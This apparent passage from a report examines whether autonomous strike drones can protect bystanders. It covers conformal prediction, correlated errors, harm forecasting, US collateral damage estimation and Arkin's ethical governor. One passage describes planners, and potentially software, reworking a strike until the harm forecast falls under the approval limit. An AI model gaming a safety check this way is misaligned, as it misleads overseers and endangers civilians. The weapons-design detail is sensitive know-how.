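The guarantee holds for any model, though a bad one returns "both" more often. But it requires the new person and the *n* earlier ones to be exchangeable. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, define this as a joint distribution that stays the same when the cases are reordered. In other words, the way the new person entered the data doesn't set him apart from the others. Someone picked at random from the same crowd on the same day meets this condition, but someone in another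 town six months later probably doesn't.

In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) tested what happens without exchangeability. They trained networks to find tumours in tissue images from three clinics. The guarantee held for other images from those clinics but failed for images from two new ones. It also failed when they kept the original clinics and changed only the proportions of healthy and diseased tissue. When a drone flies from a trench to a village, both the setting and the proportion of civilians change.

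Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics restored the guarantee. Other versions of the method tolerate some shift without recalibration. According to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), one of them requires knowing precisely what kind of shift to expect, and in practice it returned much larger sets than necessary.

The guarantee, even when it holds, is an average over everyone. Suppose α is 1% and the software gives wrong sets to 10 of the village's 1,000 people, as the guarantee allows. If those 10 are all bystanders with the set "fighter", and the 10 real fighters get the same set, half the people the drone would attack are bystanders. When Mehrtens and colleagues tested such sets on skin conditions, the sets contained the right answer as often as promised overall, but less often than promised for melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and more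 often for common moles.

Engineers can calibrate on bystanders alone, so that at most a share α of them get a set without the label "bystander". If α is 1%, about 10 of the village's 990 bystanders could still get such a set. Lowering α to one in 10,000 would require calibrating on at least 9,999 people known to be bystanders, all exchangeable with the people the drone will meet. With fewer, the position in step 3 lies beyond the end of the list, so every set has to include "bystander" and the drone never attacks.

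People the detector misses need a separate guarantee. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that first calibrates the detector's confidence cut-off, so that missed objects count as errors. Taylor and colleagues applied this first step separately to each kind of weather and lighting. This brought misses at night back within the 20% limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

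### Abstaining

A recognition system that can abstain gives no answer when its confidence is too low. When a hospital's image-reading system abstains, a doctor looks at the image instead. An autonomous drone without a radio can't refer the decision to a person, so abstaining means breaking off the attack. This protects bystanders when the software's confidence is low, but not when it confidently mistakes a bystander for a fighter or fails to detect them at all.

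Conformal prediction's guarantee doesn't apply to single-label sets taken on their own, so it doesn't support a rule of attacking only when the set contains the single label "fighter". Mehrtens and colleagues warn against such uses. With two classes and a 90% guarantee, the software might return only the correct label for 80% of people, both labels for 10% and only the wrong label for 10%. It could also meet the guarantee by returning both labels for 90% and only the wrong label for 10%, in which case every single-label set would be wrong.

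They recommend a different method, selective classification, which measures accuracy only on cases where the model's confidence exceeds a cut-off. Engineers can raise the cut-off until the accuracy is high enough, with a statistical correction for chance. But each increase leaves fewer labelled cases, and in their test the accuracy that the method could guarantee eventually fell because too few remained to support a strong claim. This guarantee also holds only for conditions like those in the calibration data.

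A drone that abstained often enough would protect nearly everyone, but it would be useless to its owners. They would then have a reason to make the software ignore weaker signs of doubt, as they would if a detector gave too many false alarms, and this would put bystanders at greater risk.

### Why repeated looks help less than expected

A drone's camera takes many images a second, so the software can judge a person ten times, but this helps only to the extent that the errors are independent. If each look has a 10% chance of error and the errors are fully independent, all ten are wrong with a probability of 0.1¹⁰, or once in ten billion cases. If a single cause produces the errors, such as a branch that looks like a rifle, all ten looks are wrong 10% of the time, which is no better than a single look.

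Most real cases lie somewhere in between, but even a rare shared cause of error greatly raises the chance that every look is wrong. Suppose that something about the person makes every look wrong in 1% of cases, and that errors in the remaining cases are independent, with an overall error rate of 10% per look. The chance that all ten looks are wrong is then about 1%, which is a hundred million times higher than if all errors were independent, and even a thousand looks would not bring it below 1%.

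Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of independent judgments. For *N* judgments whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured ρ for language models that answered forecasting questions. It averaged 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single model. Forecasts are very different from aerial images, but successive video frames of a motionless person may be even more alike than these models' answers.

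A second check helps most if it is unlikely to fail in the same way as the first. A view from another side may show that an apparent rifle is a branch, and a thermal camera doesn't depend on daylight. Using a different model on the same image is less reliable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes, so replacing two mediocre models with two good ones may reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch by comparison. No combination of cameras and models can determine a person's status if it depends on something they can't observe, such as where a man carrying a spade is going.

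### Shared mistakes across a fleet

Soldiers make mistakes partly for individual reasons, such as tiredness or poor eyesight, but drones of one type usually run the same trained model. CNAS points out that a flaw in one autonomous weapon is likely to exist in all identical ones, so an army has to consider the damage that all of them could do before anyone corrects the flaw.

Suppose an army sends 100 drones to 100 villages, and each drone has a 1% chance of mistaking a local work coat for a uniform. If the errors are independent, the army should expect an average of one mistake per operation. If the drones share a model and the villagers all wear the same coat, there may be no mistakes in 99 operations and 100 mistakes in the next. The average is the same, but commanders could learn little about the danger from a series of successful operations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises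 the theoretical concern that when institutions all use one model, their errors become perfectly correlated. In practice, drones' errors would be less than perfectly correlated because they don't see identical images.

Using several models does not always make an individual safer. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that relying on one algorithm in hiring, lending and criminal justice is less harmful than critics suppose. A simple calculation partly supports the same conclusion for drones. Suppose ten drones pass over a farmer one after another, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking him for a fighter. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one attacks him is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If they all run the same model and see him in the same way, the chance is 10%.

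Requiring several models to agree before any drone could attack would protect the farmer only if the models failed on different people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites work showing that, for many tasks, several equally accurate models disagree about individual cases, so finding such models may be possible to some extent. But the models could still share the same mistakes if the same annotators labelled the training images for all of them.

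If the drones share a model, engineers can correct a fault in the whole fleet with one update. But someone must first notice that the people killed were bystanders and trace their deaths to the software. Drones already in the air without a radio link would keep flying with the old version.

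## Predicting who will be hurt between decision and impact

Even if the software finds everyone near a target and classifies each person's status correctly, it can't determine whom the attack will harm, because the drone takes several seconds to reach the target. In that time, people may enter or leave the area, and the drone may explode somewhere other than planned.

The constraint limits H(*a*), the average number of bystanders that attack *a* would harm. To forecast it, the software takes every bystander who might be nearby and estimates the chance that this person will be there at the moment of impact. It multiplies this by the chance that the explosion would injure someone at that spot, and adds up the results:

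H(*a*) = sum over all people of P(present at impact) × P(injury if present)

If a person's status is uncertain, the software can also multiply by the probability that he or she is a bystander.

Take a drone that is ten seconds away from a parked military truck. All the numbers are invented.

| Person | Chance of being there at impact | Chance of injury there | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman at a market stall | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
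| Cyclist riding towards the truck | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| First possible resident of a nearby house | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Second possible resident | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

The total is 0.47. A program that counted only people already visible near the truck would include just the woman and get 0.09. With a limit of 0.1, it would allow the attack, although the total is nearly five times the limit.

Very different attacks can have the same average number of injuries. In this example, the chance of injuring at least one person is about 40%, if the four risks are independent. An attack with a 1% chance of setting off an ammunition store and injuring 47 people also averages 0.47 injuries. A designer who wants to prevent rare disasters therefore needs a second limit, on the worst plausible outcome.

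### People who move and people indoors

Someone walking at 1.4 m/s can be up to 2.8 m from their last known position after two seconds and up to 14 m after ten, so the area the software has to consider becomes 25 times larger. Knowing the person's direction and speed narrows that area, but people turn round, particularly if they hear a drone.

*“Mistakes” in War* (2024), by the lawyer Oona Hathaway and the reporter Azmat Khan, examines more than 1,300 US military assessments of reported civilian harm from air strikes in Iraq and Syria. In more than half of the cases the military accepted as credible, someone had entered the camera's view between the weapon's release and its impact. These cases accounted for only 10% of the casualties the military acknowledged. The military is also most likely to notice these cases on its own, because the camera is already pointing at the target.

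After a strike on a man at a funeral in Mosul killed two civilians, investigators wrote that the civilians' presence "could not be predicted to reasonable certainty". That may be true of those two people, but people can be expected to come and go at a funeral, and a forecast can include people nobody has seen yet. For example, if someone passes a target every 20 seconds and stays within reach of the explosion for 5 seconds, an average of 0.25 people are within reach at any moment.

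People indoors are harder to include in the prediction because a camera may not record any sign of them. According to Hathaway and Khan, failure to detect civilians was a factor in about a fifth of the cases in the Pentagon's records, but in nearly three-quarters of the deaths and injuries at the sites New York Times reporters visited.

On 17 March 2017 US forces bombed a building in Mosul to kill two snipers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ISIS Explosives Contributed to 105 Civilian Deaths in March Airstrike* reports that they did not know 137 civilians were sheltering on the lower floors. A year earlier, a Dutch aircraft had attacked a university building in the same city using a seven-week-old forecast. By then two families were in the building, preparing to leave, and seven civilians died. Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm* notes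 that a forecast that old was still permitted.

### Explosions that are larger than planned or in the wrong place

The chance of injury depends on where fragments fly, what shields people from them, and what else explodes. In a 2017 strike in Mosul, the bomb set off explosives hidden in the building, and 105 civilians died. The attackers did not know about the explosives, so even the most accurate model of the bomb would have underestimated the deaths.

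In June 2015, the planners of a strike in Hawija, also in Iraq, knew that their target was a car-bomb factory. They forecast no civilian deaths and listed a shed as the nearest civilian concern, but as many as 70 civilians died. The officer in charge of targets later wrote that secondary effects are "impossible to estimate with any level of accuracy", according to The Intercept (2022), but zero was still a poor forecast for bombing a building full of explosives in a city.

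The same officer said his staff had spent hours reworking the plan to make the forecast "executable", meaning low enough for approval. Software could do this without anyone intending it. Suppose it compares 100 versions of an attack that would each harm one bystander, and its forecast wrongly shows no harm for five of them. If it searches for a version below the limit, it will choose one of those five.

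A drone can also miss its aim point, or crash on the way, as in Zaporizhzhia. Suppose the drone in the example has a one in ten chance of exploding at a bus stop on its route, where each of the eight people waiting would have a 50% chance of injury. This adds 0.1 × 8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the expected harm. Because the drone now reaches the truck only nine times in ten, the original 0.47 falls to 0.42, but the total rises to 0.82.

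### Breaking off the attack

The rule therefore has to cover the whole flight, from launch until the drone can no longer hurt anyone. Breaking off the attack is also an action with its own H(*a*). A drone that turns away still carries explosives and has limited battery power. It might crash into a house, or land in a field where a child finds it. To abort safely, the drone needs a place to go, enough power to get there, and a route with few people under it.

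The drone also needs time to react. If it is flying at 30 m/s and takes one second to recognise a person and two to turn away, its last chance to abort comes about 90 m before the target. It can't spare anyone who appears after that, even if the camera shows them clearly.

Crewed systems have the same difficulty. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), a report for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, found that people and vehicles moving unnoticed into the target area were a leading cause of civilian harm in recent US operations. By the time an operator noticed them, it was too late to abort the attack or steer the weapon elsewhere. Operators often zoom in just before an attack, so they see less of the surroundings. A drone with a fixed lens also sees less of the surroundings as it approaches the target.

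A human supervisor could order an abort, but only over a working link. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a weapon that can't complete its attack within the intended time and area to stop the attack or get further input from an operator. A drone without a radio can't get that input, yet the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists the ability to operate where communications are poor or absent as an expected benefit of autonomous weapons. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that such a system may act faster than a commander can intervene.

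Designers have to decide what the drone does when its communications link fails. If it continues the attack unless someone tells it to stop, jamming can block an order that would have saved a bystander. If it stops unless someone tells it to continue, the enemy can defeat every attack by jamming, which gives the drone's owners a strong reason to prefer the first design. An earlier edition of the Department of Defense directive took a middle course, under which a weapon whose targets a human selects was not allowed to select new ones after losing contact.

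A drone that decides on board to abort needs no communications link, but jamming can still interfere with the abort. If the drone navigates by satellite and loses the signal, it may recognise a bystander in time but be unable to find the empty field it should divert to.

### How the United States estimates collateral damage

The US military calls its procedure for forecasting civilian harm collateral damage estimation. The public text is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). An edition from July 2024 has since replaced it, according to a training syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, so some details may have changed. In the 2015 edition, staff must answer five questions before an attack:

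1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected buildings or hazards such as toxic chemicals within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method reduce the damage and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilians will the attack probably kill or injure?
5. Would that harm be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

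Analysts work through up to five levels of detail. They mark the area around the target where the risk would be unacceptable and look for anything civilian inside it. If they find nothing, they rate the risk as low and stop. Otherwise they go to the next level, where the analysis is more detailed and the crew faces more restrictions. They estimate the number of casualties only at the fifth level, partly from tables of population density.

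At the first three levels, a low rating means that a person standing in the open has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. Twenty people just outside the marked area, each with a 9% risk, would still add 1.8 to H(*a*).

The method assumes that the weapon works as designed. It leaves out secondary explosions and passers-by whose presence analysts can't predict with reasonable certainty. A low rating would therefore not reflect the risk to the cyclist in the example, or the risk of a drone hitting the wrong building. The instruction sensibly tells commanders to keep the danger of secondary explosions in mind, but it doesn't include a way to calculate that danger, which a program would need.

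When time is short, troops or aircrew make a quicker estimate, usually by word of mouth. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a "degraded mode" that increases risk. A drone making its estimate in flight has even less time and no trained analyst to consult.

Better feedback could improve the method, but sources disagree about how much it already gets. Lewis and Ilachinski write that nobody calibrates the models against the results of real operations. The Pentagon says it routinely updates the method with analyses of weapons and strikes, according to Defense Daily. Records of past strikes can also be wrong. Just Security cites an internal US review of 21 cases in which investigators visited the site. In 19 of them, the investigators found civilian casualties that earlier assessments from aerial video had missed. A model trained on the video assessments would underpredict civilian casualties,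 because its data would record many harmful strikes as harmless.

### What CNA found about the causes

Lewis and Ilachinski drew on CNA's analysis of about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm and distinguish two main causes. The first is misidentification, in which attackers strike civilians they mistake for a valid target. In the second, the target is valid but the attack also harms civilians nearby, usually because the attackers did not know the civilians were there or the weapon had unexpected effects.

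The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Between 2006 and 2008, US and allied forces in Afghanistan tried to reduce civilian harm, assuming that it happened near valid targets. The number of incidents kept rising. CNA later found that in about half of them, attackers had mistaken civilians for valid targets. A more precise weapon doesn't help in these cases, because it makes attackers more likely to hit the civilians they are aiming at.

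A footnote in the 2015 instruction on damage estimation attributes most incidents to misidentification, but Hathaway and Khan report it in only 4% of the cases the military accepted in Iraq and Syria, and in 17% of those that reporters investigated on the ground. The two sources cover different wars, but the military is also poorly placed to find its own misidentifications, because it records the dead as fighters until someone shows otherwise.

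CNA proposes different uses of AI for the two causes. The last column of the table adds a limit of each.

| Cause | Proposed use of AI | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentification: observers lose a fighter's car and follow a civilian's | Warn that the car is no longer the same one | A car that was civilian from the start |
| Misidentification: attackers overlook a hospital's red cross | Recognise protected symbols | A hospital with no visible symbol |
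| Unnoticed civilians: someone walks into the target area | Watch the surroundings continuously and send an alert | People who arrive too late for an abort |
| Unnoticed civilians: a family moves in after the forecast | Compare old and new images for signs such as extra cars | A family that leaves no trace outside |

These tools seem feasible. Australia's armed forces have tested symbol recognition in the field, and in June 2025 the software company Palantir demonstrated a planning tool that flags passing civilians, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes. But users of Palantir's tool can confirm or reject what it flags, and most of CNA's proposals also alert a person. A drone with no link to an operator would have to call off the attack on the alert alone, so every false alarm would stop an attack needlessly.

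Lewis and Ilachinski are less confident that armies will want such tools. They saw no military choosing equipment for its value in protecting civilians. In 2025 the Pentagon cut its centre for civilian protection from about 40 people to 9, according to the Department of War.

### When is harm excessive?

Even a perfect forecast would not be enough to decide whether an attack is lawful. The rule of proportionality, in Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". To apply this rule, a program needs numerical values for the harm and the advantage, and a way to convert one into the other.

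The harm side combines deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property. Chatham House (2018), a research institute in London, argues that injury includes disease and could in principle include mental harm. The military advantage is less well defined. Gisel, in *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, a report on a meeting of about 20 experts, notes that the law does not define "concrete" or "direct", the words it uses to describe that advantage. The value of destroying a truck also depends on the wider battle, about which a drone may have very little information.

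The law also doesn't set how many civilian casualties a given military advantage can justify. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of language models on military rules, includes a question about an attack that would probably cause 15 civilian casualties and bring a "significant" advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions, so a model can answer correctly without assessing whether 15 casualties would be excessive.

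Some researchers think that numbers can approximate the comparison. The roboticist Ronald Arkin included a harm estimator in his design for a program that can veto attacks. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tests language models against a threshold from US practice, the non-combatant casualty value. This was the maximum number of expected civilian casualties at which a commander could approve an attack. The United States removed it from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of the campaign group Human Rights Watch regretted the removal because, in her view, such a number forces commanders to discuss what harm is acceptable.

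*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates a human and an AI system weighing military advantage against harm together. The simulation started with a lawful balance, but under high uncertainty the advantage became negative while the expected harm stayed high. The advantage depended partly on how much authority the modellers chose to give the human and the AI. The simulation shows that a computer can weigh the numbers once someone supplies them, but it gives no reason to think the numbers are right.

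Some doubt that there are correct numbers to use in this weighing. Gisel quotes a report to the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which describes the rule as a comparison between "unlike quantities and values", and an Israeli manual, which states that there is no set formula. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) concludes that the weighing depends on the situation and will usually involve some human control. Others reply that people are not very good at this weighing. At a *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024), one technical expert said that autonomous weapons could comply with the law better than humans do.

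The two camps disagree less about extreme cases. The ICRC's 1987 commentary acknowledges that some attacks leave no room for doubt and others give reason to hesitate, and says that civilians' interests should prevail when there is hesitation. Software could perhaps recognise that flattening an occupied apartment block to destroy one radio is excessive. The sceptics' objection is strongest in cases between the extremes, where experienced commanders would disagree.

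A programmer who wants the drone to make the legal comparison has to supply an exchange rate and defend it. The programmer can instead set a fixed limit on H(*a*) for every target, which needs no exchange rate. This rule is stricter than the law, so the drone will pass up many attacks that the law permits. A person must still confirm that the target has real military value.

The stricter rule, a fixed limit on expected civilian harm, is easier to program and check, but it depends just as much on the forecast. The US investigation of the 2017 Mosul strike concluded that the attackers had weighed the need to kill two snipers against the potential harm to civilians. The law judges commanders by the information reasonably available to them at the time, and the attackers did not know that civilians were sheltering in the building. A fixed limit would therefore not have stopped the strike, and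 a drone with poor sensors would fail to detect civilians more often.

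## A separate program that can forbid an attack

A forecast of harm protects bystanders only if it can stop the attack. One way to make this possible is to put a separate veto program between the software that chooses an attack and the hardware that carries it out. The program checks each proposed attack against the rule and can forbid it.

The most detailed published design is the "ethical governor", which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his team developed at Georgia Tech from 2007 to 2009. The US Army supported the work with a three-year grant of $300,000, according to Communications of the ACM. The name refers to the governor on James Watt's steam engines, which kept the engine within set limits but did not drive it.

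### How the governor sorts responses

In the notation of Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, the drone's control software reacts to each situation by proposing a response, ρ. The set P contains every response open to the drone, from flying on to firing a missile. The lethal responses fall into two subsets, P_l-ethical and P_l-unethical, and the drone must never carry out one from P_l-unethical. The governor can be written as a function:

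G(ρ) = ρ, if ρ is not lethal or belongs to P_l-ethical

G(ρ) = ø, if ρ belongs to P_l-unethical

The symbol ø stands for the null response, which means no attack. In the prototype, the aircraft then resumes its mission. The governor may also substitute another acceptable response, and it reports the broken rule to the planning software and the operator.

Nobody can list every unethical response in advance, so the governor checks each response against constraints to determine whether it is allowed. A prohibition describes when the drone must not attack. One of the prototype's prohibitions is true if the software has identified a target near a cultural landmark. An obligation describes when the drone must attack, for example because its orders cover enemy convoys. The governor permits an attack only if every prohibition is false and at least one obligation is true.

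In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan go beyond what the law requires by making an obligation a condition of each attack, so that a person is answerable for every use of force. Before launch, the operator must read the mission's obligations and accept them one by one.

The governor checks only lethal responses. A command to steer round a building would probably not count as lethal, so a governor might not have checked the manoeuvre that failed in Zaporizhzhia. Arkin's simulated aircraft carried bombs and missiles and could fly on after a veto. If the drone is itself the bomb, it still needs somewhere to take its explosives after a veto.

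### The algorithm step by step

The algorithm runs only while people have authorised the drone to use lethal force, the attack is militarily necessary, and someone has accepted responsibility. It then goes through six steps.

1. It turns data from the sensors, the map and the mission orders into short statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". It rebuilds this list each time the control software proposes a response.
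2. It checks whether the identification of the target is certain enough. People set the threshold before the mission. If the certainty is too low, the drone may not attack, but it can try to get a better view.
3. It tests the prohibitions. If any is true, it blocks the attack. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, it also changes the person's status and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner.
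4. It looks for an obligation that is true, and blocks the attack if there is none.
5. It estimates the collateral damage of the available ways to attack and looks for one with acceptable damage. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.
6. If the attack has passed every test, a component called the lethality permitter lets the command through to the hardware.

In step 5, the acceptable damage depends on the target's importance. The prototype used the following scale, whose values the team made up for the demonstration.

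| Military necessity of the target | Highest collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

So only the prohibitions are absolute. The limit on harm to bystanders near a lawful target rises with the target's value, and at level 5 the scale allows high damage. This variable limit resembles the legal rule of proportionality, but it is weaker than a fixed limit on H(*a*), the number of bystanders an attack is expected to harm.

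### Two scenarios in a simulator

Arkin's team tested the governor in MissionLab, a program for planning and simulating robot missions. They set the control software to attack every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor.

In one scenario, an uncrewed aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a zone where it may attack. The team based this on an event in 2006, when US forces declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The control software proposes an attack, but the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so a prohibition applies and the governor blocks the attack. The governor would have done so even if no civilians had been there, because the outcome depends only on the location.

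In the other scenario, an enemy convoy is between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. No prohibition rules out every attack, and the obligation to attack enemy convoys applies. The governor rejects an option that would damage the hospital and searches until it finds one that spares both buildings. It then permits the attack, although the people in the taxi may die. The governor works as designed, but it would have had to forbid the attack if its orders were never to harm bystanders.

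The aircraft, weapons and people were all simulated. The team supplied the constraints, permitted zones, landmarks, importance of the targets and weapons' effects, and described the figures for those effects as hypothetical. Neither scenario required software to recognise people in real camera images. The tests show that the governor can apply rules to facts it is given, but not that a drone can gather those facts.

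The team also built an "ethical adaptor", which compares the damage observed after an attack with the forecast. If the damage was worse, the adaptor raises a number called guilt. As the number passes set thresholds, the adaptor disables the drone's weapons for the rest of the mission, starting with the most destructive. In the demonstration, ground forces reported that two civilians had died. Without such a report, the drone might miss the deaths, just as it had missed the people before the attack. The calculation gives guilt less weight on important missions, so the same deaths restrict the drone less. The adaptor cannot restrain a drone that destroys itself in its only attack.

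### How a missed bystander passes every test

Suppose a woman is asleep under an awning beside an enemy truck, and the detector misses her. The truck has the lowest military necessity, so the governor should allow no collateral damage.

| Test | What the governor receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Enemy truck, with certainty above the threshold | Passed |
| Prohibitions | Target inside the permitted zone, no protected site nearby | Passed |
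| Obligations | The order to attack enemy vehicles applies | Passed |
| Collateral damage | No bystanders within reach, so no expected damage | Passed |
| Final decision | No reason to block | Attack permitted |

Every test gives the correct result for the information the governor has. If the list had included the woman, the expected damage would have risen above "none" and the governor would have blocked the attack. The certainty threshold doesn't help, because it applies only to the truck.

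Misidentification can cause an even worse failure. If the software mistakes a farmer with a spade for an enemy soldier, an order to attack enemy soldiers appears to apply to him. The obligation, meant as an additional safeguard, then becomes a reason to attack him.

The design therefore depends on the governor receiving accurate information about who is present. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that the necessary recognition was beyond the state of the art in most situations, but they expect it to surpass human performance eventually.

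### Sharkey's objection and Arkin's reply

Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, calls the governor a "back-end system" that relies entirely on information from systems others have yet to develop. He writes that it has no sensors of its own and no way to tell the difference between "a granny in a wheelchair and a tank". In his view, robots lack three things they need to distinguish civilians from fighters: adequate sensing, a definition of a civilian that a programmer could use, and common sense about what is happening on a battlefield. He suspects that this common sense may require more computation than is practical.

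Sharkey also divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem, which the governor tries to solve in step 5, is finding the least harmful way to carry out an attack. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all, given the harm that would remain. In the prototype, people had already decided this when they filled in the scale of acceptable damage.

The article *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* objects to the components' names because terms such as "ethical governor" and "guilt" suggest moral abilities that the software doesn't have. It proposes "weapons disabler" as a more neutral name for the guilt mechanism.

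Arkin concedes much of the technical point. *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* describes his work as "baby-steps" and a proof of concept, far from something an army could use. He calls recognising targets, and people who are out of the fight, a profound challenge. He sees "no fundamental scientific barriers" to solving it, at least in narrow situations, but expects that to happen "not soon and not easily". *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, also by Arkin, lists distinguishing fighters from civilians among the "daunting problems remaining".

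The two researchers therefore largely agree about what the governor could do, but they disagree about whether recognition will ever become good enough. Sharkey was too pessimistic about vision. In 2012 he thought machines might gain some limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances over the next fifty years, but current models can already describe many scenes in detail. His objection about definitions has held up better, because a person's status may depend on facts that no image shows.

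Arkin's optimism depends partly on robots having many kinds of sensors and a network that supplies data from many vantage points. A cheap drone with one camera and no radio has neither. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) still asks how anyone can ensure that a robot with a governor classifies people correctly when fighters wear no uniforms.

### Monitors, shields and barrier functions

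Engineers have since developed other kinds of veto program, mostly for civilian machines. A runtime monitor checks a system against a written rule while the system is running. For example, a monitor on a delivery drone could require the drone to slow below 2 m/s within one second whenever a person is less than 20 m away.

*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes a robot with an ethical layer that checks each option just before the robot acts and forbids any action that a simulation predicts would harm a human. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports that Shim and Arkin adapted the governor to monitor interactions between patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The robot steps in when a patient or caregiver breaks a rule. A needless intervention interrupts a conversation, which is much easier to accept than a failed attack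 in a war.

A monitor that reacts only once a rule has been broken may act too late on a fast aircraft. A shield instead forbids any action that leads to a state from which the machine can no longer avoid an accident. To find these states before operation, engineers build a model of the machine's possible states and actions, and a program works backwards through it from the accident.

Suppose a drone is 5 m from a person, moving towards them at 3 m per time step, and can reduce its speed by 1 m per step. If it starts braking now, it covers another 2 m, then 1 m, and stops. If it takes one more step at full speed first, it will be 2 m from the person and still need 3 m to stop. The shield therefore makes it brake immediately.

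A control barrier function does something similar for continuous movement. Engineers choose a function *h* of the machine's state that is zero or more whenever the state is safe. The controller may use only commands that satisfy

rate of change of *h* ≥ −α*h*

where α is a positive number that sets how quickly the machine may approach the limit. As *h* gets closer to zero, it has to fall more slowly, so it never becomes negative.

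For a drone that must stay at least 5 m from a person who is standing still, *h* can be the distance *d* minus 5 m. If the drone can change its speed almost instantly, the condition becomes

approach speed ≤ α(*d* − 5)

With α = 0.5 per second, the drone may approach at up to 10 m/s when it is 25 m away and up to 2 m/s at 9 m, and it must stop at 5 m. If the control software commands a higher speed, the filter substitutes the closest permitted command, whereas a simple veto would cancel the action.

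Engineers can also allow for a limited measurement error. If the person may be up to 3 m closer than measured, the filter subtracts 3 m from the distance, and the permitted speed at a measured 25 m falls to 8.5 m/s. But this margin doesn't help when the detector misses a person, because the filter then has no distance to correct. A barrier function that relied on the detectors that found nobody in Vinaykumar and Kamasani's darkest images would not limit a drone's speed near people in similar darkness.

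Civilian drones have an easier task than armed ones. A delivery drone should keep its distance from everyone, so its software has to find people but doesn't have to tell bystanders from fighters.

### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof can establish that a veto program follows its rules for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs tried. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes how researchers checked a governor for a robot that works near a person and dangerous objects. If the person seems to be walking towards danger, a planner suggests places where the robot could intercept them, and a simulator predicts the outcome of each. The governor ranks the options by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety before obedience, and obedience before the robot's own survival.

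To check the governor, the researchers isolated it and gave it every possible combination of predicted outcomes. Three options with four yes-or-no predictions each would give 2¹², or 4,096, combinations, few enough for a computer to check them all. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) gives an example of a property that researchers can check this way. If the robot chooses an action that makes it fall into a hole, every alternative must also have had a bad outcome, such as the human falling in or colliding with something.

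Applied to Arkin's governor, a proof of this kind would establish that

for every list of statements *e*: if the governor permits an attack given *e*, no prohibition is true according to *e*.

But to protect bystanders, a stronger claim would have to hold:

for every real situation *w*: if the drone attacks in *w*, no prohibition is true in *w*.

The second claim follows from the first only if *e* correctly describes *w* in everything the prohibitions refer to, and the proof doesn't show that it does. Suppose a prohibition forbids any attack with a bystander nearby, and the detector misses one in five people who are alone near a target. Even with a complete proof of its logic, the governor would permit one in five of the attacks it should have blocked because a lone bystander was near the target.

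The proof also doesn't establish that the constraints correctly express the law. A proof about a shield or barrier function depends on how accurately its model describes the aircraft's movement, which wind or a damaged motor can change. Engineers also need to show separately that every attack command must pass through the veto program and that the program responds in time.

Proofs can still rule out programming errors that tests might miss, so anyone investigating a wrongful attack can focus on the inputs, the rules and the hardware.

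### False vetoes and pressure to loosen the rule

A strict veto can stop many lawful attacks if the detector reports people who aren't there. Suppose a drone checks for bystanders 50 times during its approach, and each check has a 2% chance of a false alarm. If a single alarm stops the attack and the errors are independent, the drone will call off 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, of attacks with nobody near the target.

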